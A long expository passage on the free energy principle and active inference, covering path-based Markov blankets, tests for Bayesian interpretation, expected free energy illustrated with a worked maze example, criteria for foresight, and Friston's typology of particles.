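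Defenders of the principle conceded some points. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argued that the critics had misunderstood how surprisal and free energy are related, but credited them with improving understanding of the principle's scope. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that the derivations he examined were largely correct and that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a formulation in terms of paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Coupled pendulums are also simple systems, so an argument that starts from their blanket should show that the usual formulation is appropriate for them.

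### Whole histories instead of present states

The factory program shows why paths might help. Someone who knows today's part can still learn a good deal about the machine from the number in the file, because that number also reflects parts from earlier days. Inside and outside are therefore not independent given the present state of the boundary. By the strict definition, the program and its file have no Markov blanket, because the file keeps a record of earlier parts. This makes the strict definition a poor start for a theory of inference, since it excludes a system because that system accumulates evidence.

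Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, define the boundary by its whole path through time. Inside and outside count as separate if their paths are independent given the boundary's path. The derivation does not assume a steady state, which is a clear advantage for describing anything that grows, learns or dies.

The new condition is also much easier to meet. Suppose time runs in steps, each variable has its own independent noise, and the inside and outside start out independent. Since the inside does not act on sensory states, nor the outside on active states, the probability of a complete history is a product of factors, none of which involves both inside and outside. Given the boundary's entire history, this product splits into one part for each side, so the two sides are independent. An earlier push from the boundary no longer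 makes them dependent, because it is part of the known history. The number in the file follows from the sequence of parts, so it no longer counts against the program.

Friston and colleagues assume that the laws governing the motion stay fixed over the period of interest. If those laws are non-linear, the paper's equations are accurate only for short times. Actual paths coincide with the most likely ones only in things large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible. Friston and colleagues also say, cautiously, that internal paths "look as if" they infer external ones.

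The path-based version therefore addresses the complaint that too few systems qualify, but it makes qualifying less informative. If almost anything with the right pattern of influences has a boundary, having one is little evidence that a system infers. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg made a similar point by describing a steam engine and its Watt governor as performing active inference.

### Is "adaptive" a fact about the system?

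On a realist reading, a system has beliefs and a boundary that investigators discover, while on an instrumentalist reading both belong to the investigator's model, which is good if it predicts accurately and economically. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, take a strongly instrumentalist view. They warn that describing a system as literally performing inference risks mistaking the model for the system itself, which may be only a complex physical or statistical mechanism.

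For a realist, calling a system adaptive means that the system compares possible futures, while for an instrumentalist it means that our best model of the system includes such a comparison, so the label could change with better data. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that nobody can model the firing of individual neurons from brain scans that record only much larger volumes of tissue. If our data are too coarse, a system that plans might look as if it acts only by reflex, so the coarser the data, the more provisional the label "mere" should be.

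This does not make the label arbitrary. We choose whether to count the file as part of the program, but that choice does not affect whether editing the number in the file would change the day the machine stops. Anyone can test this by editing it. Similarly, once we have fixed the variables, it is a fact about the system whether its actions would change if its predictions did. "Adaptive" can therefore describe the system itself, though always relative to a stated boundary and level of detail.

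Behaviour alone may not reveal this fact. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of agents choosing among three options, each with some probability of a win or a loss. They gave the group a fixed boundary and treated it as a single agent, then estimated the generative model that best explained its choices, although nobody had programmed one into the group. They say the method requires clearly defined observations and actions, at least one suitable candidate model, and behaviour informative enough to tell the candidates apart. These requirements are sensible for any attribution of inference, but if every candidate model infers, the best-fitting one will too. The candidates should therefore include one that does not infer, such as a rule to repeat any choice that has just won.

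### When do internal states behave like beliefs?

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor proposed a stricter test in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). For a system that receives inputs and changes state, an interpretation consists of a model of a hidden cause and a map that assigns a belief about that cause to each state. The interpretation is consistent if, for every state and every input that the model allows, updating the belief assigned to the old state by Bayes' rule gives the belief assigned to the new state. The test does not require a steady state or a Markov blanket, and the model does not have to be true of the system's surroundings.

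The factory program with its file passes because the state n stands for odds of 2ⁿ to 1, and a good part both doubles the odds and moves the state to n + 1. Suppose a different program resets its number to 0 after every good part. A good part takes it to 0 from both −1 and −4, but Bayes' rule gives odds of 1 to 1 starting from −1, and 1 to 8 starting from −4. One state cannot stand for both odds, so this program does not reason about the machine under the original model. It could be consistent with another model, in which a worn machine never makes a good part and a sound one may wear out on any day. A good part would then prove that the machine was sound when it made the part, so earlier faults would no longer matter.

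Consistency is not enough, because every system has a consistent interpretation under some trivial model. We can interpret a pebble as holding one unchanging belief about the weather and treating everything that happens to it as irrelevant. An interesting interpretation has to assign different beliefs to different states. In 2022 Biehl and Virgo extended the approach to action, asking when a system's outputs are also the best choices given the beliefs assigned to it.

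### A working rule

The claim that a system infers something is more than a redescription if it could have turned out to be false. The investigator should therefore state the boundary, the hidden cause and the model in advance, and credit the system with inference only if some internal state meets three conditions. First, the state carries information about the hidden cause that the present input lacks. Second, it changes with new inputs roughly as Bayes' rule requires under the stated model, including inputs that the investigator did not use to choose the model. Third, altering the state directly changes the system's later behaviour in the way one would expect from the altered belief.

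The factory program meets all three. If someone changes the number in its file from −4 to 4, the program should stop the machine after nine faulty parts in a row instead of one. The pendulum clocks fail at the outset on Kirchhoff and colleagues' own account, in which the beam's motion already contains everything you could learn about one clock from the other.

The rule makes it hard for systems without memory, which give a fixed response to each input, to qualify as inferring. Some of them may deserve to, but almost any set of fixed responses matches the posterior of some model, so a match is weak evidence of inference. An investigator would need independent grounds for the model, such as a record of how training or natural selection shaped the responses to fit the actual frequency of their causes.

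Passing the test does not make a system adaptive. The factory program infers the machine's condition, but it stops the machine at −5 without predicting the consequences of stopping it or letting it run.

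## Second step: testing whether action depends on predicted consequences

Besides keeping count, the factory program could estimate how many faulty parts the machine would make by the end of the week if it were worn, weigh that number against a day's lost production, and decide whether to stop the machine. Its action would then depend on predicted consequences, as adaptive active inference requires.

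Active inference researchers usually make such comparisons with expected free energy, which scores a policy by the outcomes it is likely to bring. A system could compare futures without this score. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns that calculating free energies for a system is no evidence that it has an explicit generative model or updates any beliefs. Expected free energy is still useful because it shows what looking ahead involves and which behaviour would reveal it.

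### Scoring a future that has not happened

Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits an observation that the system has already made. A planner has no observations from the future, so it averages over the ones it predicts. Let Q(s | π) and Q(o | π) be the probabilities it assigns to hidden states and observations at some future step if it follows policy π. Let P*(o) stand for its preferences, written as a probability distribution in which desirable observations have high probability. The expected free energy for that step is

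G(π) = E[−ln P*(o)] − E[D[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]]

where E means the average over predicted observations. The first term is the expected cost. An observation with a preference of 0.9 costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and one with a preference of 0.1 costs 2.303. The second term is the expected information gain, the average distance between what the system believes before the observation and what it would believe afterwards. Lower scores are better, and a policy's total is the sum over its steps. The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

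The same score has another form. Write H for entropy. The expected cost equals D[Q(o | π) ‖ P*(o)] + H[Q(o | π)], and the information gain equals H[Q(o | π)] minus the average entropy of observations once the hidden state is known. Subtracting one from the other removes H[Q(o | π)] and leaves

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P*(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

where the second average is over predicted hidden states. The first term is risk, the distance between what the system predicts and what it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the system knew the hidden state.

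*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that this form still contains the information gain, divided between the two terms. It also describes certain models, with linear dynamics and sensors that are equally noisy everywhere, in which every policy brings the same information gain, so the gain cannot favour one policy over another. A planner of this kind predicts the consequences of its actions but never chooses an action in order to gain information.

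Some writers measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, which can give a different score. *System-level nonequivalence* cautions against treating the versions as interchangeable, so anyone who claims that a system minimises expected free energy should say which version they mean.

### Choosing a policy, or rolling downhill

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / (the sum of exp(−G) over all the policies)

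Policies with lower scores are more likely, but none has a probability of exactly zero. The version in *Sophisticated Inference* has two more terms, one for habit and one for how well each policy explains what the agent has observed so far. Neither term affects the probabilities when an agent without habits chooses its first move. Friston and colleagues then take the next action from the most likely policy.

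A system can also lower its free energy without scoring any policies. It can change its active states, a, in whichever direction reduces its present free energy fastest:

rate of change of a = −∂F/∂a

Ramstead and colleagues describe self-organisation in general as a flow towards a minimum of free energy. Following this slope downwards takes some account of consequences. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that calculating the slope requires a forward model, which specifies how an action would change what the system senses. Some versions also track rates of change, and so extrapolate a short way ahead. But a system that only follows the slope cannot accept a rise in free energy now for a larger fall later, just as a hiker who only walks downhill cannot cross a ridge to reach a deeper valley.

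Mere and adaptive active inference differ in what a system's internal states compute, but both kinds of system obey the same physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) reports a simulated agent that explored a picture of a face by choosing eye movements with low expected free energy. Its model contained no preferences, so it chose where to look only by the information it expected to gain. The monograph suggests that such purposeful behaviour may derive from the same equations of random motion that underlie classical physics. That is plausible, since a planning brain is made of cells that respond to local forces. For the same reason, an investigator who describes a planner in enough physical detail will find only responses to local forces, and has to look for the predictions at a coarser level.

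### A maze in which looking costs a meal

In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues describe a game with three arms. The winning arm is either the left or the right, the middle arm reveals which, and a player who has committed to the left or right can't switch. The player gives up little by looking first, because a blind guess is as likely to lose as to win. Foresight is easier to recognise when the player has to give something up to look, as in the following maze.

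An animal stands at a junction. There is food in the left arm or the right arm, each with probability 0.5, and whichever arm has it will supply a meal at every step. The animal can't leave an arm once it has entered. At each step its preferences are 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food. Instead of entering an arm, it can spend one step without food looking at a cue that points to the correct arm 90% of the time. It doesn't care which way the cue points, so the cue itself costs nothing. (A complete set of preferences would cover the cue too, but this would only add the same constant to every step of every policy.)

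If the animal enters an arm at once, its expected penalty is the average of 0.105 and 2.303, which is 1.204. It also learns where the food is, a gain of ln 2 = 0.693, so it scores 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. Each further step adds 1.204, because the animal must keep whatever it found and has nothing left to learn.

Looking carries a penalty of 2.303, since that step certainly brings no food. The cue reduces the entropy of the animal's belief from 0.693 to 0.325, a gain of 0.368, so the score is 1.935. When the animal then follows the cue, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, but on arrival it gains the remaining 0.325 of information, so this step adds nothing to the score. The other form of the formula also gives zero, because the animal now predicts food with probability 0.9, exactly as it prefers, so there is no risk, and the contents of an arm are unambiguous. A third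 step adds 0.325.

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once: expected cost | 1.204 | 2.408 | 3.612 |
| Enter at once: information gain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| **Enter at once: score** | 0.511 | 1.715 | 2.919 |
| Look first: expected cost | 2.303 | 2.628 | 2.953 |
| Look first: information gain | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| **Look first: score** | 1.935 | 1.935 | 2.260 |

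Looking becomes the better choice only at the third step, so an animal should gamble if it plans one or two steps ahead and look if it plans three ahead.

Applying the softmax to the three-step scores gives looking a probability of 0.49 and each arm 0.25. An animal that takes the most likely policy will look, but one that picks at random according to these probabilities will gamble about half the time. Multiplying every score by 4 before applying the softmax raises the probability of looking to 0.87. A single gamble does not show that the animal failed to plan, so an investigator should watch many trials.

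### Foresight without curiosity

Over two or three steps, both policies yield the same total information, 0.693 nats, because entering an arm reveals everything that the cue could. The information term therefore cancels, and expected cost alone produces the same switch to looking first at the third step. The table therefore doesn't show that an animal that looks first wants information. Counting meals gives the same switch. Over two steps, entering at once brings 1.0 meals on average and looking first brings 0.9. Over three steps, the averages are 1.5 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

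Looking first is thus a sign of foresight, and does not by itself show a separate drive for information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, argues more generally that a planner that cares only about reward, but foresees how its own beliefs will change, already gathers information whenever doing so raises its total expected reward. The value of information is the difference in expected reward between this planner and a naive one, which predicts the results of its actions but plans as though it will learn nothing along the way. Adding an information bonus to the naive planner's reward makes up some of this difference, and Wei proves a limit on how far the resulting planner can fall short of the best one.

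This matters because the standard form of expected free energy is the one the naive planner uses. It scores fixed sequences of actions, such as "look, then go left, then stay". *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that such a score cannot represent the plan "look, then go wherever the cue points", in which a later action depends on what the agent sees. The table uses the recursive rule from *Sophisticated Inference*. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) sets out this rule as the cost and information gain of the next action, plus the average score of the later actions that would follow each possible observation. The table's figures assume that the animal always takes the best of those later actions.

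A planner restricted to fixed sequences would never look first in this maze. It scores "look, left, stay" as though it would enter the left arm without having seen the cue, so the last two steps each carry a penalty of 1.204. It also counts 0.693 of information for entering the arm and 0.368 for the cue, which together exceed the information available. After subtracting both, the total is 3.649, against 2.919 for entering at once. Adding more steps leaves this gap of 0.731 unchanged. Without the information term the gap would be 1.099, so the term helps, as Wei's result would lead us to expect, but not enough to make the planner look first. The limitation also affects reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, while the recursive scheme can do so over any finite number of steps.

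Simulations show the same weakness. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested a standard planner in a small maze with a nearby cue, and it visited the cue in all 200 trials. In a larger grid, where reaching the cue took a detour of several steps, it never visited the cue and reached the rewarding goal in only 45% of trials. Kouw then changed the planner's preferences so that a loss was much worse than waiting, and it visited the cue in all 200 trials and missed the rewarding goal in only one. The planner had the same information term throughout, so knowing that an agent's formula includes this term doesn't help much in predicting whether the agent will seek information.

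An experimenter could detect a separate drive for information only by offering information that doesn't help the agent get anything else it wants. Friston and colleagues say that expected free energy makes agents seek information beyond what a task requires. In the maze, food and no food differ in cost by 2.197 nats, and learning how a fair coin landed is worth 0.693 nats. If the animal's model included a coin unrelated to the food, the animal would therefore give up nearly a one-in-three chance of a meal to see how it landed, whereas a planner that minimised only expected cost would give up nothing.

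### Does the score follow from the theory?

The usual argument for expected free energy is a reductio ad absurdum. If every state of an organism changes to lower free energy, so must the states that determine its policies. An organism that expected to follow policies that raised its free energy would not be the kind of system the principle describes, so any system of that kind must expect to minimise free energy in the future. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues argue instead from physics, using expected free energy to specify the most likely paths of a system's internal and active states.

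Millidge and colleagues object that the reductio doesn't lead to this particular formula. The most direct way to extend variational free energy to a future step is to keep its structure and average over predicted observations, which gives

E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P*(o, s)]

where P*(o, s) is a generative model biased towards preferred observations. They call this the "free energy of the future". Expected free energy has Q(s | π), the belief before the observation, in place of Q(s | o, π), the belief after it. The substitution is equivalent to subtracting the information gain, so they conclude that the drive to explore is present "by construction" and does not come from free energy minimisation.

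Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on how the modeller writes the preferences. Under the assumptions they use to obtain cost minus information, adding the information gain back leaves only the expected cost. An agent that minimised expected cost would neither seek nor avoid information for its own sake, and would still look first in the three-step maze.

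Their own proposal is to minimise the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This divergence has the same information term as expected free energy, and it becomes variational free energy once the observation arrives, so one formula covers both perception and planning. Under the same assumptions, it leaves ambiguity out of the score, so the cue's unreliability no longer counts against looking. Over two steps in the maze, looking first would score 1.609 and entering at once 1.715, so this agent would look one step sooner than an agent that minimised expected free energy.

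Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, does not use expected free energy. The derivation, which first appeared in November 2025, treats future states and observations as additional hidden variables, and the agent minimises a single divergence between its approximate beliefs and its model. For past observations, this divergence is variational free energy. For the future, it differs from a true expected free energy only by an entropy term. Kenny points out that the standard formula, despite its name, is not the expected value of a variational free energy. Its usual derivation relies on two approximations that together make future states and observations independent of each other. Observations would then carry no information about states, so the information gain that the derivation is supposed to produce would be zero.

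Kouw moves the drive for information from the objective into a constraint. The agent minimises expected cost but must expect to gain at least a certain amount of information. The solution is a softmax over policies in which information gain has a weight, γ, determined by how demanding the constraint is. If the agent would meet the constraint anyway, γ is zero and information gain has no influence. At γ = 1, the policies are exactly those of expected free energy. On this account, the standard formula is one setting among many, so singling it out would require a further reason.

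Bert de Vries (2026) defends the opposite view in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. He derives planning by expected free energy as a case of minimising variational free energy, so that perception, learning and planning share a single objective. According to Kouw's account, derivations of this type add "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which make informative policies more probable from the start. The expected free energy formula then follows from the theory only because the modeller has put the preference for information into the model.

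Researchers also disagree about which formula needs deriving. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines four common formulations and two ways of setting up the problem. In the first set-up, all four follow from a single definition, but nobody had justified that definition, and an agent could not have arbitrary preferences about what it observes. The second set-up has a justification, but only for two of the four formulations.

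The critics have the stronger argument. Expected free energy is a reasonable objective for modellers to choose, but nobody has shown that a system must minimise it to persist. The survival of a bacterium or a business therefore doesn't prove that it scores policies. However, the test for adaptive active inference doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Kenny's planner predicts the states that each policy on a list would bring about, then chooses the one whose predicted states are closest to its preferred states. It would pass the test without calculating expected free energy.

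### Four signs, and what can imitate them

One sign of prediction is acting before an error arises. A homeostatic reflex does nothing while a variable is at its proper value, so an animal that acts then must be responding to something else. Kiverstein and colleagues mention an organism that seeks food when it anticipates needing energy. But evolution or an engineer can also build in anticipation, such as a body clock that rouses an animal before dawn, and this can be mistaken for prediction. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can make the early action pointless and let the animal learn this. An animal that leaves its burrow early because it predicts food at the feeding place should stay in once it has learned that the food now comes to the burrow, whereas a body clock would keep waking it at the same hour.

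Accepting a real loss to get information is better evidence. Choosing the informative arm in Friston and colleagues' three-armed game involves no such loss, because all the options have the same expected cost. Even an agent that never considers its next move picks that arm, because it offers the most information. An agent may also seek information without predicting what its actions will do. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes a learning method called PRIME, which rewards an agent for the novelty part of information gain and does not learn a model of how actions change the environment. An animal may look at every junction out of habit, because it has often done well after looking. Similarly, a language model that asks a clarifying question may have learned only that such questions are usually well received.

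The maze can be used to distinguish a planner from these imitations. Over three steps, looking first yields, on average, two meals times the cue's reliability, and entering at once yields 1.5, so looking is better only if the cue is right more than 75% of the time. A planner should stop looking as soon as it learns that the reliability has dropped to 60% or that only two steps remain. A habit would change only after a run of disappointing trials, and an agent with a bonus for novelty might never change. However, an agent that never looks may still be a planner that considers only fixed sequences of actions or whose sensors are equally noisy everywhere.

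A third sign is that the system changes its behavior at once when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose a rat has learned that one lever delivers sugar water and another delivers pellets. The experimenter makes the rat ill after it drinks sugar water away from the levers, then returns it to the levers with both deliveries switched off. If the rat chooses by predicting what each lever will bring, it should immediately press the sugar lever less. If it has only learned that pressing that lever is good, it will keep pressing it, because nothing has happened at the lever to teach it otherwise.

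Reflexes that depend on bodily need can produce the same change. A snail with a full gut may stop feeding because the gut suppresses the feeding reflex, not because the snail predicts that another mouthful would be worth less. The experimenter must therefore check that only the action leading to the revalued outcome changes, and must keep the smell and sight of that outcome out of the test. A machine might also store a separate rule for each goal and switch rules when its goal changes. Giving it a goal in a layout where it has never pursued that goal will show whether it can work out a new route or only retrieve an old one.

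The most direct evidence would be internal states that encode predicted futures and alter the system's behaviour when someone changes them. Both parts are necessary. Finding encoded predictions does not show that they guide the system's choices, because they may have no influence on what it does or may have lost whatever would make them useful. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) studies artificial agents that plan by imagining sequences of future states, and measures how much task-relevant information disappears when the agent imagines a future without new observations to correct it.

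Experiments that change an internal state can also mislead, because a state that only triggers an action may look like a prediction of the action's outcome. Suppose certain cells in the animal's brain become active just before it enters the left arm. They might encode "food on the left" or simply "turn left", and stimulating them would send a hungry animal left in either case. The experimenter can distinguish the two by combining stimulation with revaluation, stimulating the cells after the food has made the animal ill. A stronger prediction of food on the left should then send the animal right, but a command to turn left would still send it left.

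An engineer can test the factory program with its new forecast in the same way, by raising the predicted number of faulty parts and leaving the count in the file unchanged. If the program then stops the machine sooner, and stops it later when someone lowers the price of a faulty part, its action depends on what it predicts. If it still stops the machine at −5 in both cases, its action depends only on the count.

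## Third step: grading how far ahead a system models

The factory program forecasts to the end of the week. If it forecast a year ahead, it could weigh repairs against the price of a new machine. If it also tracked the seasons, it could allow for faster wear in damp weather. A longer forecast extends the period over which the program compares actions, whereas tracking the seasons adds a slower process to its model of the machine without adding anything to compare. Both are ways of modelling more of the future, and attempts to grade systems by their foresight have not always distinguished between them.

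### Moving the target before the error arrives

In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word "allostasis" for regulation that changes the target of a homeostatic reflex in advance. For example, if a higher level of control lowers the target for body temperature from 37° to 36° in the evening, the body is suddenly one degree too warm, although nothing has disturbed it, and the ordinary reflex begins to cool it. Corcoran and colleagues explain an animal's reaction to a predator in the same way. Its heart rate rises before it starts to run because the higher level has changed the reflex's target.

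They also apply the term "allostasis" to behaviour that forestalls a need, such as buying food before getting hungry. Someone who shops and cooks when there is a takeaway next door stays hungry for longer because they expect home cooking to benefit their health or budget. That requires comparing two courses of action, whereas lowering a temperature target in the evening requires only a clock. The term therefore covers both mere and adaptive active inference, and this ambiguity underlies much of the dispute over which organisms have cognition.

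### Three imaginary bacteria

Corcoran and colleagues separate these abilities by imagining three versions of a bacterium-like creature. The simplest version tumbles whenever its nutrient shortage has grown, and it cannot remember where it has been.

The next version has parametric depth, meaning its model has levels that track slower and faster changes. It contains a molecular clock with a period of about 24 hours, and it lives in a fluid that thickens as it cools at night, so swimming then takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra effort as a sign that it is in a poor spot, and it tumbles more often. Over time it comes to associate high energy use with one phase of its clock, whatever it does, and it shifts its most energy-intensive chemistry to the warmer hours. It does this without sensing temperature, by detecting a regular change in its own energy use that its actions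 do not explain.

Because the slower level draws on many days, it can outweigh a single morning's measurement. Suppose the clock predicts that swimming at dawn will take 10 units of energy, today's measurement is 18, and the creature gives the clock nine times as much weight as the measurement. Its estimate is (9 × 10 + 1 × 18) / 10 = 10.8, so it starts its day as usual even though the water is much colder. This is sensible if the cold is a brief fluctuation, but a problem if the climate has changed, because the creature can revise the slower level only gradually. Corcoran and colleagues give the example of moving from a European winter to an Australasian summer.

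Parametric depth lets a creature prepare for what is coming but not choose between futures. A bird that recognises another bird's song has to track notes and phrases, which change at different speeds. To decide which of two singers to attend to, the bird would also have to predict what it would hear from each.

The third version adds temporal depth, so it can predict the results of alternative actions. In its world, sunlight may dry up the nutrient, which makes tumbling into unknown territory riskier on a bright day. Suppose, for illustration, that staying put leaves the creature without food with probability 0.4 in any weather, and that tumbling does so with probability 0.2 in shade and 0.8 in sun. If p is the probability of sun, tumbling carries a risk of 0.2 + 0.6p, so it is better only when p is below one third. A creature that makes this calculation can change its behaviour as soon as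 it learns that the sun is out, provided its model includes the effect of sun on nutrient. When p is close to one third, it also has good reason to check the light first. The creature with only a day clock would have to adjust its habits over many sunny days.

Comparing policies takes time and energy, and Corcoran and colleagues assume that the benefits outweigh this in the long run. In a stable world they might not, and a system could then do better with a good clock.

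Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for the third kind of creature, because only it can detach itself from the present and work out what it would sense under conditions that may never occur. The day clock's predictions are always about the world the creature is in, and the creature's senses gradually correct them.

"Mere and Adaptive Active Inference and the Degrees of Self-Evidencing" does not assign the three models to particular groups of organisms. Bacteria may not fit the simplest model, because they combine information from several senses, and even *E. coli* shows signs of a daily rhythm. Corcoran and colleagues would call a bacterium cognitive if experiments showed that it sought out information to plan its next move, but not if a simpler mechanism explained its behaviour.

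Their boundary only partly matches the one between mere and adaptive active inference. They cite that distinction in a footnote about creatures that never act on their surroundings and survive only because their niche never changes. Such creatures are not adaptive, they argue, because adaptability requires some capacity to stay viable when conditions change. By this standard even the simplest of the three bacteria is adaptive, since tumbling helps it find food. If being adaptive means selecting actions by their predicted consequences, only the third qualifies. The stricter sense is the one that the tests of prediction apply to. (The same footnote notes that the story of the sea squirt eating its own brain is an exaggeration.)

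### Is preparation enough?

Sims and Kiverstein replied in 2021 that this account requires too much for cognition. Gough (2023) sets out their case in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*. They argue that an organism that acts ahead of a need is already minimising expected free energy, and that this is enough for cognition. The organism need not imagine anything, because a body that fits its surroundings embodies a model of them. On this view, bacteria, and plausibly all living things, have allostatic control and therefore cognition. They add that a sharp boundary would exclude organisms that seem to learn and remember, and would discourage researchers from looking for gradations.

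Tetsu Saigusa and his co-workers exposed slime mould to a spell of cool, dry air once an hour, which slowed its crawling. After three spells they kept the air warm and moist, and the mould still slowed down when the next spells were due. It had picked up the rhythm and acted before any error arose. But internal oscillations that fell into step with the dry spells, as Huygens's clocks did with each other, would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that the mould compared slowing down with carrying on.

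Purslane seedlings raise the same difficulty. They grow away from light with a colour balance like that of light reflected by leaves, and so avoid neighbours that have not yet shaded them. Natural selection could have produced this response to colour without any seedling predicting shade.

The disagreement depends on what "minimising expected free energy" means. If it means ranking policies by their expected free energy, acting in advance is not enough to show that an organism does this. If it means behaving in the way that would rank best, a well-timed reflex qualifies, but then the claim adds little to the observation that the organism prepares for what usually comes next.

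Gough thinks both sides have misunderstood the purpose of defining cognition. Neither side appears to deny that the other's favoured capacity exists, and calling one of them "cognition" doesn't explain how it arose. Someone can also decline to call bacteria cognitive without underestimating them, just as someone can deny that a sophisticated robot is alive and still be impressed by what it does. Corcoran and colleagues worry that using the word more loosely would obscure a fundamental discontinuity, but Gough points out that there could be significant discontinuities among cognitive systems too. He finds both definitions too precise and too partisan to help researchers who disagree about how widespread cognition is.

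This is good advice for sorting systems. For example, we can say that slime mould learns a rhythm without deciding whether it has cognition, and then ask separately whether it compares possible futures.

### Sorting particles by what influences what

Friston and colleagues take a different approach in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, the paper that defines boundaries by whole histories. They call anything with such a boundary a "particle", whatever its size, as long as it has internal states whose most likely path corresponds to a belief about the outside. They then sort particles using three pairs of terms.

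An inert particle, unlike an active one, has no active states. An observer can learn about a particle's internal states only through its actions, so nobody could tell whether an inert particle was inferring anything. Friston and colleagues use this to rule out claims about minds in inert things, such as the interior of a black hole.

A conservative particle is an active particle whose sensory, active and internal states have practically no random fluctuations, so these states follow their most likely paths. In a dissipative particle, random fluctuations matter. Fluctuations tend to average out in large things, and Friston and colleagues say one could argue that all large particles are conservative.

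Fitting an expected free energy to a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system has foresight or ranks policies. Friston and colleagues derive an equation in which the surprisal of a conservative particle's internal and active paths equals an expected free energy, so the particle looks as if it seeks preferred sensations and information about their causes. If all large active particles are conservative, they all look like this. That would include a pendulum clock, if we accept that its position is an active state.

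A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states have no direct influence on its internal states. In general, a particle's internal states can respond to its senses, its actions and each other:

rate of change of μ = f(s, a, μ)

In a strange particle, the actions drop out:

rate of change of μ = f(s, μ)

In an ordinary particle, they remain. By definition, a strange particle's most likely internal path must also correspond to a belief about the hidden causes of its sensations. This correspondence exists if different sensory histories always lead to different internal histories.

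The particle's own actions are among those hidden causes. A passenger who sees the next train slide past the window cannot tell from that sight alone which train is moving. A strange particle is always in this position with respect to its own movements, because only its senses directly affect its internal states. Its belief, Q(η, a), therefore has to cover both the outside and its own actions, whereas an ordinary particle's belief covers only the outside.

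Friston and colleagues describe a fish that appears to be searching for food. From the fish's point of view, the water happens to carry it in a way that delivers food to its mouth. The fish expects this, and its body reflexively fulfils the expectation. Friston and colleagues allow that a fish could also learn that it has some control over what it senses.

They associate strange particles with agency, and with a move from control to planning and from homeostasis to allostasis. But they concede that these contrasts depend on the period considered, which they deliberately leave vague. Some conservative particles may respond only to the immediate future, while others may look much further ahead. So we cannot tell how far ahead a particle models just from knowing that it is strange.

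### A strange thermostat

Friston and colleagues mention thermostats only as an example of how conservative particles behave, but a simple electronic thermostat can meet the conditions for a strange particle too. Let η be the temperature of the room, s the temperature of the sensor, μ a smoothed reading held in the circuit, and a the output of the heater, which falls smoothly as the reading rises. The room warms the sensor, the sensor changes the reading, the reading controls the heater, and the heater warms the room. The reading follows the sensor according to

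rate of change of μ = r × (s − μ)

where r is a positive constant. The heater's output does not appear in this equation, so it affects the reading only through the room and the sensor. If noise in the device is negligible, the thermostat is conservative. Different sensor histories also produce different histories of the reading, because rearranging the equation gives s = μ + (rate of change of μ) / r. Anyone with a complete record of the reading could therefore recover the sensor's temperature. The thermostat meets the whole definition.

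A mechanical thermostat might fail this test simply because it isn't a particle. If we count its bending metal strip as the sensor and its electrical contact as the active state, it has no internal state left, and a particle needs one.

The electronic thermostat's inference about its own heater is trivial because its "belief" about what the heater is doing adds nothing to the fact that the sensor controls it. According to Friston and colleagues' equations, a conservative particle's sensory history leaves no uncertainty about its actions. In the thermostat, the sensor's temperature determines the reading, which determines the heater's output.

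Improving a thermostat can stop it from being a strange particle. Suppose an engineer connects the heater directly to the circuit so that the device can detect when the heater has failed. The heater's output now affects the internal states without passing through the sensor, which makes the thermostat an ordinary particle. This change makes the device more capable but removes the feature that Friston and colleagues associate with agency, and neither version compares possible futures. The typology identifies a real difference in how systems are connected, but whether their actions depend on predictions has to be tested separately.

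### Planning without knowing one's own actions

Planning does not require this feature either. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) uses simulations to compare agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them from observations. These action-unaware agents resemble strange particles in this respect, but the paper does not discuss strange particles, and its agents are not conservative because they select actions partly at random.

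Both kinds of agent rank policies. An action-aware agent knows its past actions, so its policies differ only in their future actions. For an action-unaware agent, each policy is a complete sequence of actions from the beginning of an attempt to the end. At every step, this agent scores each sequence by combining variational free energy, which measures how well the sequence explains its observations so far, with expected free energy, which evaluates what the sequence would lead to. For example, if the agent finds that it has moved one square to the right, it gives less weight to sequences that began with a step down.

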